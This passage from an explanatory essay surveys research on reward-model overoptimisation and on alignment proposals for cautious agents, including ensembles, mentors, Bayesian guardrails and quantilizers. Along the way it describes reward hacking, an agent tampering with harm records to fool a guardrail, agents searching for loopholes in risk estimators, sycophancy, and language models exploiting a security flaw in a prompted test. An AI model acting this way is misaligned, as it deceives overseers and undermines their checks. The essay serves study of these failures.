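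The reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual method predicts their choices using the same formula as RENEW, but with scores r̂ in place of log-probabilities, so the further answer A scores above answer B, the higher the predicted chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to fit these choices, so it raises the scores of answers with any feature that tends to go with being preferred. In one set of summaries, for example, the preferred ones were slightly longer than the rejected ones. A reward model that scores longer summaries higher will be right more often than not on such pairs. If none of the summaries is very long, the data contain no evidence that doubling the length makes a summary worse.

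### How the search finds overrated answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. The optimizer's curse applies to these answers as it does to plans. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still pick badly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy among the best answers matters more than overall accuracy.

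Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Designers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a score r̂ is 2 too high, the multiplier is too large by a factor of about 7 at λ = 1, and about 22,000 at λ = 0.2. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for the true reward lost to such errors, in which the errors appear inside this exponential.

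### The true score peaks and falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive at the scale required, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

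The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d (α − βd) for best-of-N
- d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, α is the early gain from optimisation and β is how quickly errors eat into it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the other at d = exp(α/β − 1).

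For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt and fall back to zero with about 200 billion. Best-of-N is therefore hard to push far past its peak, whereas reinforcement learning moves further from the original model with every training step.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

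### What newer measurements add

The pattern also appears in other designs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Many developers now score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay for rubric rewards on prompts unlike those used in training.

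*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a reason. In the rubrics it examined, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation extra data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

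σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. The logarithm also means that adding data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

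Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that growth was slow.

Not every reward model has a false peak within reach. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with known correct answers, using 32 answers per prompt (N = 32). Only six of the 65 combinations had top-scoring answers that were worse than average, all in programming. In one of these, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. In three others, picking the top-scoring program was worse than picking at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at N = 32. These results can't rule out a decline at larger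 N, since the top 0.1% of scores hardly matters until N reaches about 1,000.

### When the top scores are mostly errors

Some kinds of error can't produce a peak. If true quality and error are independent and both normal, an answer's expected quality rises in proportion to its score, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. As Gao and colleagues note, the fall in the gold score must therefore have some other cause.

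One candidate is heavy-tailed error, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Suppose the true quality of answers is standard normal, and a reward model's score is quality plus an independent error. If the error is also standard normal, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, about one answer in 1,000 scores above 10, but only one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Nearly all the answers that score above 10 are therefore ordinary ones with a huge error. Expected quality is about 1.1 at a score of 5, 0.4 at 10 and 0.2 at 20, so past a certain point a higher score means lower expected quality.

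Kwa and colleagues prove that, when a reward model's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers that score above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. In the example, answers that score above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts, its average score rises by at least as much, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Neither change improves the answers. These policies exist, but the theorem doesn't prove that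 training will find them.

Gui and colleagues analyze the cases in between, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. With normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average quality of a random answer. If bad answers instead have noisier scores than good ones, it can fall below that average even with normal errors, because the highest scores go to the noisiest answers. In one simulated case where best-of-N declined for this reason, the reward model still ranked answers with 83% accuracy.

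It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial text with very high scores, but the text they found raised scores only modestly, and the base model would almost never write it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The independence assumption also seems to fail in practice, so the declines researchers have measured may come from errors that depend on an answer's style or quality.

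### Ensembles of reward models

If a reward model overrates an answer because of quirks in that one network, other networks might score the answer lower. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The setup followed Gao's, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

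In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score did not decline when answers were chosen by the ensemble's minimum score or by its mean score minus a variance penalty. It did decline with noisy labels when answers were chosen by the mean alone, because one very high score can raise the mean. All three methods beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

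Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Ensembles reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, to compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't. In best-of-N summarisation with a single reward model selecting the summary, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original policy in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained model and 90% with an ensemble from five.

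Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when trained for factual accuracy, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. All the members rewarded these changes, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

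The reward models in an ensemble can all make the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a language model's answers far from the human comparisons used to train the reward models, to where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that enlarging an ensemble of reward models doesn't remove a bias that its members share.

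Coste and colleagues' findings may differ partly because they used the same gold model to supply the labels and to score the results. A bias in the labels would therefore have counted as true quality.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A warning that doesn't rely on disagreement might catch some shared errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features for an answer. It trains only on typical answers from the language model, so its predictions should be worse for unusual ones. Best-of-N then picks the answer with the highest

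r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, T is the reward model's features and P is the prediction of them. Some exploring agents receive a bonus for this kind of prediction error, known as curiosity. The researchers call the penalty "caution".

The predictor was trained on answers to school-level maths problems (GSM8K), then tested on GSM8K, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). A language model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

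| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. This reflects how poor the reward model was on those tasks more than how well the penalty detects error.

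In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the difference in weight between two people's laundry. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model ranked first set out every step at length but reached 50 pounds instead of the correct 100, and it did not use the required format for the final number. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

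Both examples suggest that the penalty works partly as a check on format. This is useful if typical answers follow the format and tend to be right, but it would also penalize an excellent answer in an unusual style. Because lists already made up about 8% of the answers in Eisenstein's data, a penalty for unfamiliarity might do little to stop an assistant from overusing them.

When the predictor had to match a random network's features, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it could predict the features of unusual answers too.

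A designer can also search less. Gui and colleagues used half of each dataset to decide whether to lower N, the number of answers sampled, and tested the choice on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six problem cases. Soft best-of-N, which picks at random but favours high scores, did about as well. Soft best-of-N helped only modestly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where robot actions with over-optimistic scores were chosen more often as N grew. No single setting in that study was best for both safety and task completion.

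### Why producing the answer doesn't correct its score

When the robot drives at the phantom doorway, the collision contradicts its model. A language model can write an overrated answer without any such contradiction, because the answer exists and only its rating is wrong. During training, the same reward model gives the answer the same high score each time, so further training makes the answer more common. To correct the error, a person or a program with access to the right answer has to re-rate the language model's answer.

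*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this remedy in simulation, with a gold model as the judge. Repeatedly collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model brought it closer to the gold model and reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how long a false rating can last. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% because of a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

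The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The pattern also spread to responses without that personality, and was probably reinforced when some of the model's own answers went back into its training data. OpenAI traced the cause only after users and staff had noticed the mentions across several models. It then removed the reward that caused them and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same pattern.

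## Proposals from alignment theory for agents that act cautiously under model error

ChatGPT's goblins did little damage, and a slow robot that hits a wall can back away and try another route. The researchers who propose the designs below worry more about mistakes that nobody can undo. Their designs matter more if an agent that pursues imaginary rewards is competent enough to do serious harm.

### Is an agent that chases nothing dangerous?

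On the milder view, hallucinated reward is a kind of incompetence that failure will correct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the best argument for this view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, though they make it for a different purpose. They observe that a humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and stay there. A coding agent that acts at random on an energy grid's software may cause minor problems, but it would need real skill just to get a change accepted. In their mathematical model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from pursuing a slightly wrong goal with extraordinary competence.

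The agent that Marklund and colleagues describe knows how the world works but has the wrong reward. An agent with a faulty world model may have the right reward, and its errors about the world should make it less effective. If Marklund and colleagues are right about how competence affects danger, such an agent should usually be less dangerous.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot built to travel on grass and dirt paths. Its engineer defines the reward using a program that classifies terrain. The classifier was never trained on lava, so when the robot reaches some, the classifier's output is meaningless and the reward for crossing is arbitrary. The robot may drive into the lava, even though it navigates well everywhere else.

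An agent can be competent at some things and not others, and the milder view holds only if it is bad at everything. A robot that picks one of four directions at random will follow any particular 20-move route about once in a trillion attempts, but a robot with an accurate map and one false belief about what lies at the end of the route will get there on the first attempt. As with an optimistic agent, the robot will then correct its belief only if it survives the failure and can learn from it.

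### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent for worlds where some mistakes are permanent. It starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, and a probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of the total probability. It then picks the policy with the best worst case:

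max over π of [ min over ν in the top models of V(π, ν) ]

This is robust planning with a set of models that changes as the agent learns. Suppose β is 0.95, and the models that predict a wall at the phantom doorway together have 10% of the probability. The top models must then include at least one of these, so the doorway's worst case is 0 and the robot takes its usual route. If the wall models have only 1%, the top models may leave them all out, in which case the robot drives into the wall. Raising β to 0.995 would prevent this, because the top models would again have to include a wall model.

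Such an agent would avoid anything unfamiliar, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

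Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the agent asks for help less and less often.

Their safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened, even one nobody has described, provided the agent's models are complex enough to detect it. Suppose E is the robot's first fall from a ledge and μ is the true model. The list also contains a model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the robot falls, no evidence can favour either model, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, does not change. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model is always among the top models. Every plan that causes a fall then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

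The chance that the agent ever causes E by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, getting this chance down to 1% requires a β of 0.99999. The true model's prior could be far smaller than 0.1 on a long list, but Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the agent time to gather evidence for it.

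The same pessimism applies to good events that have never happened, so the robot may need its mentor to take it through each new kind of door for the first time. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that a computer could run only with very simple models, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its properties.

The exception for the mentor is also larger than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. The agent learns to favour heads however close β is to 1, so an observer who sees every choice eventually becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased. The observer would probably never have become that certain if the mentor had made all the choices. Cohen and Hutter consider this partly a good result, because the agent has found a way to outperform its mentor.

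But by their theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that convinces the observer. So the mentor usually makes that choice, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the record close to convincing the observer. A designer who relies on the mentor never to cause a disaster therefore has to trust the mentor in situations that the agent created and the mentor alone might never have reached.

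### Blocking actions that might do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a separate guardrail responsible for caution, rather than the agent itself. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. It has a prior over theories of the world, each of which predicts how likely harm is.

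Averaging those predictions can hide a danger that only an improbable theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Their estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm with chances of 0.1%, 2% and 90%. The weighted average is about 5%. With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops the last theory and estimates 2%, which is less cautious than averaging. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three and estimates 90%.

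The guarantee depends on a fact that Cohen and Hutter also use. If the true theory is on the list, the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory and never underestimates the risk.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated set of ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depended on known features and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so reward and safety conflicted. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games per setting.

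There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The theorem is sound, but in this test the guardrail rejected almost every action as α approached zero, where the guarantee is useful. This prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. At middle values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. At high values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

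The threshold has to be set carefully even when the risk estimates are perfect. A guardrail that uses the true risk and allows any action with a risk of up to 10% could permit 25 actions in a row at that level, and the chance of an explosion would then be 93%.

Someone also has to record what counts as harm. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't separate them. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the theory about recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a small enough α would probably keep both theories under consideration until then. If the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

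These proposals leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator. The optimizer's curse applies here too. If each dangerous action has an independent 0.1% chance of looking safe, an agent that considers 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does.

Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" is a larger design along the same lines. The system would have no goals and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, with explicit uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on a separate AI agent. Because the Scientist AI would not search for rewarding plans, it would have no incentive to favour theories that make a plan look good. The agent it supervises would still search for such plans, though, and might find ones whose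 risk the Scientist AI underestimates.

### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which addresses uncertainty about how good outcomes are, whereas the designs above mostly address uncertainty about what will happen. The robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interprets it based on the environment the designer had in mind.

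The robot assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well where they expect to use them. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward r* would write down the reward r̃ is proportional to

exp( b × the average true reward of a robot that follows r̃ in the design environment )

where b measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If the design environment contained no lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The stated reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about the value of lava stay at its prior.

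The same reasoning can help at the phantom doorway if the error is in the predicted reward. Suppose the designer knew a building where every door-coloured surface was a real door. In that building, "reward door-coloured surfaces" and "reward going through doors" would have led to the same behaviour. If the robot gives each a 50% chance of being the intended reward, driving into a door-coloured wall is worth 5 on average and 0 at worst, so a cautious robot takes its usual route. But if the robot's model predicts that it will pass through the wall, the plan scores well under both rewards, and inverse reward design doesn't help.

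Averaging over the possible rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid uncertain places. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case in a sample of possible rewards. The worst case depends on where they set the zero point. If one action scores 0 under every possible reward, the robot will choose it over any action that might score slightly below 0. They got the best results by setting the zero point at the average of what the robot would have encountered in the design environment.

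They tested the method in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the squares, although the design stage had included none. In the simple versions, where the robot could identify each type of terrain, it largely avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for lava, and one reading made it look like a target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and nobody had defined lava as a category. All the methods did much worse when a classifier had already labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier might label a lava square as a target before the robot began to plan.

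Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to help, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea by having the designer compare reward functions. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot describes terrain by its colour values and considers only weighted sums of those values as rewards, its prior may not include such a reward.

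### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by estimated reward, and picks at random from the top share q. It doesn't need a list of possible rewards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser may pick an extreme strategy, while a quantilizer picks from the higher-ranked actions among those a human trader might take.

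The limit on the added risk takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Cutting the list to a share q and rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. If c(a) is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of ordinary plans causes, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as ordinary behaviour. If one in 1,000 ordinary plans goes through the phantom doorway, a maximiser that overrates the doorway always picks such a plan, while the quantilizer picks one at most 1% of the time. The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harm is or where the model is wrong.

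This limit is stricter than the KL penalties used on language models. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy could produce one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time with very little KL divergence. A quantilizer with q set to 10% could produce them at most once in 100 million attempts.

Quantilizing doesn't remove the optimizer's curse for ordinary errors. In the earlier example with fifty familiar and fifty unfamiliar plans, the plan with the highest estimate had a true value of about 1.0. A plan picked at random from the top ten has a true value of about 0.9, because most of those ten are unfamiliar too. Quantilizing helps when a few actions are disastrous, but does little when many are slightly overrated.

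According to the blog post *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action can become, no other rule achieves a higher estimated reward. But her guarantee covers only hidden costs. If actions can also have large hidden benefits, ordinary behaviour may be acceptable only because the benefits make up for the harms, and the top 10% might contain the harms without the benefits. Only plain imitation then keeps a guarantee. But if the hidden costs have a known limit, the designer may do better to maximise the estimated reward.

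Repeated choices weaken the limit. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online explanation, warns that correlations between episodes can multiply the risk. If a robot quantilizes each of ten moves separately, with q at 10%, a particular sequence of ten moves can become up to 10 billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over them.

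The base distribution also has to be safe. People rarely crash a stock market, so an agent that does so ten times as often as they do may be tolerable. This argument doesn't apply to a base distribution that treats every possible action as equally likely, which is the version that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses. The base distribution also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. With q at 10%, it suits tasks that people already do well about one time in ten.

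### When none of the hypotheses is true

All of these proposals except the quantilizer assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth or something close to it, an assumption theorists call realisability. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption about both the world and the mentor. They report that Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 result on agents that learn from an expert in settings where mistakes can be permanent requires a finite set of models that contains the truth.

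The assumption matters because Bayes' rule can make an agent very confident in a false model. Suppose a latch opens on half of all pushes, but the robot has only two models, one that gives a 90% chance of opening and one that gives 10%. The robot starts with equal belief in each. Every success multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% model by nine, and every failure divides them by nine. After 100 pushes, the numbers of successes and failures typically differ by about ten, which puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to one for whichever model is ahead.

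Pessimism barely helps this robot. With β at 0.95, it considers both models only when the numbers of successes and failures are equal, which happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise it plans with one model alone, which is equally likely to be the 90% model or the 10% model. A guardrail that keeps only the more probable theories would have the same problem.

Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is not among those being considered and the data are independent, beliefs settle on the theories that best predict the data. Those theories may be good enough for ordinary predictions, but one that predicts a thousand trips down a corridor almost perfectly can still be wrong about the ledge at the end.

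To make it almost certain that the true model is included, Cohen and Hutter start with a very large list, such as every model that a computer program could approximate. Nobody can do the calculations for a list that large. The true model's prior may also be tiny. If the model takes 1,000 bits to describe, a standard prior gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the safety theorem to guarantee anything at the outset, β would then have to be within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of 1, and the agent would take almost every bad possibility seriously. A long period under the mentor helps only if the evidence distinguishes the true model from the others.

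Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the scenarios people imagine when they consider what could go wrong before doing something risky.

### Planning with partial descriptions

In infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, hypotheses are partial descriptions of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the world matches any one of them. For example, "The latch opens on 40% to 60% of pushes" can be true even if the exact chance varies with the weather in a way the robot could never model.

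The agent values a policy by its worst expected result over the set. If the room behind the latch is worth 10 and a failed push ends the errand, a push is worth at least 4 under this hypothesis, so the robot will push if its alternative is a sure 3. An agent with several such hypotheses is meant to learn to do about as well as the best worst-case value that any true hypothesis allows.

Updating these sets is harder than updating ordinary probabilities. If the agent applied Bayes' rule to each distribution and then looked for the worst one, it might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, because the worst case for the whole plan may involve outcomes that didn't occur. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore keep track of the reward they would expect under each distribution in the situations that didn't happen, which keeps their later choices consistent with their earlier plans.

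The theory relaxes realisability but still requires at least one partial description to be true. That description also has to be precise enough to be useful. "The latch opens on 10% to 90% of pushes" is more likely to be true, but it guarantees only 1, so the robot would take the sure 3. In the phantom doorway example, the robot would need a description that allows for a wall. If all its hypotheses confidently include a door, planning for the worst case within each one won't stop the robot. A guarantee about learning still requires a mentor or some other protection from permanent mistakes.

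### False beliefs that failure doesn't correct

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents already have this kind of problem. They borrow a theory from economics about people who act sensibly on a model that can't represent the truth. These people's actions determine what evidence they see, and that evidence can support the beliefs that led to those actions.

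Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Suppose users approve of 60% of the answers that agree with them and 90% of those that correct them. An agent that could represent both numbers would correct people. But Xu and colleagues' agent has a single belief, θ, and assumes that agreeing works with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval, concludes that correcting would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If both kinds of answer usually fail, the agent keeps switching between them, because it treats the failure of one as evidence for the other. Honesty is the only stable outcome if correcting succeeds more than half the time and agreeing succeeds less than half.

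They tested six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model chose whether to agree with or correct a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and saw the results of its last ten choices. As predicted, the models settled on honesty in the expected region, often got stuck agreeing when both answers usually succeeded, and switched answers most often when both usually failed.

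This fits the theory, but also simpler explanations. An agent that repeats whatever has just worked and switches after a failure would produce much the same pattern with no model of the user. An agent that sees only its last ten choices can also get stuck because it no longer has a record of the alternative. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that knows the true approval rates, which is a weak baseline.

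In their other experiment, an agent can report a security flaw for a sure 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points if it escapes detection and −100 if it doesn't. Exploiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If the agent cannot assign that chance a value above 10%, then even when it is caught every time, its closest possible estimate is 10%, which makes exploiting look worth 80 points. It will therefore keep exploiting and losing 100 points, so failure does not correct it.

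All six language models behaved this way in the "overconfident" condition, exploiting the flaw nearly every time even when detection was certain. But the researchers had written the belief into the prompt, telling each model that it estimated the risk at less than 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The result shows that these models follow such an instruction even when doing so leads to repeated failure. It isn't evidence that training gives models beliefs of this kind, or that a belief a model had learned itself would persist through 50 rounds of failure.

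Another problem is that the "pessimistic" prompt changed the model's goal as well as its belief. It set the risk above 90% and also told the model that safety was its highest priority. In a third condition, the prompt told models to estimate the risk from their results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. They exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely even when it was above 45%. The theory allows both actions to persist in this case, so almost any rate of exploitation would have been consistent with it.

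The agent in the theorem can update its beliefs after every failure and still repeat the mistake, like the robot that kept gambling on a 10% chance. In the theorem, this happens because the truth is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build agents that cannot hold dangerously optimistic beliefs. Designers would need to know in advance which beliefs are too optimistic, and the approach has the same drawback as other forms of pessimism. A robot that could never put the chance of a new door being real above 40% would never drive into the phantom doorway on a single errand, but it would also refuse a real door after watching a hundred people walk through it.
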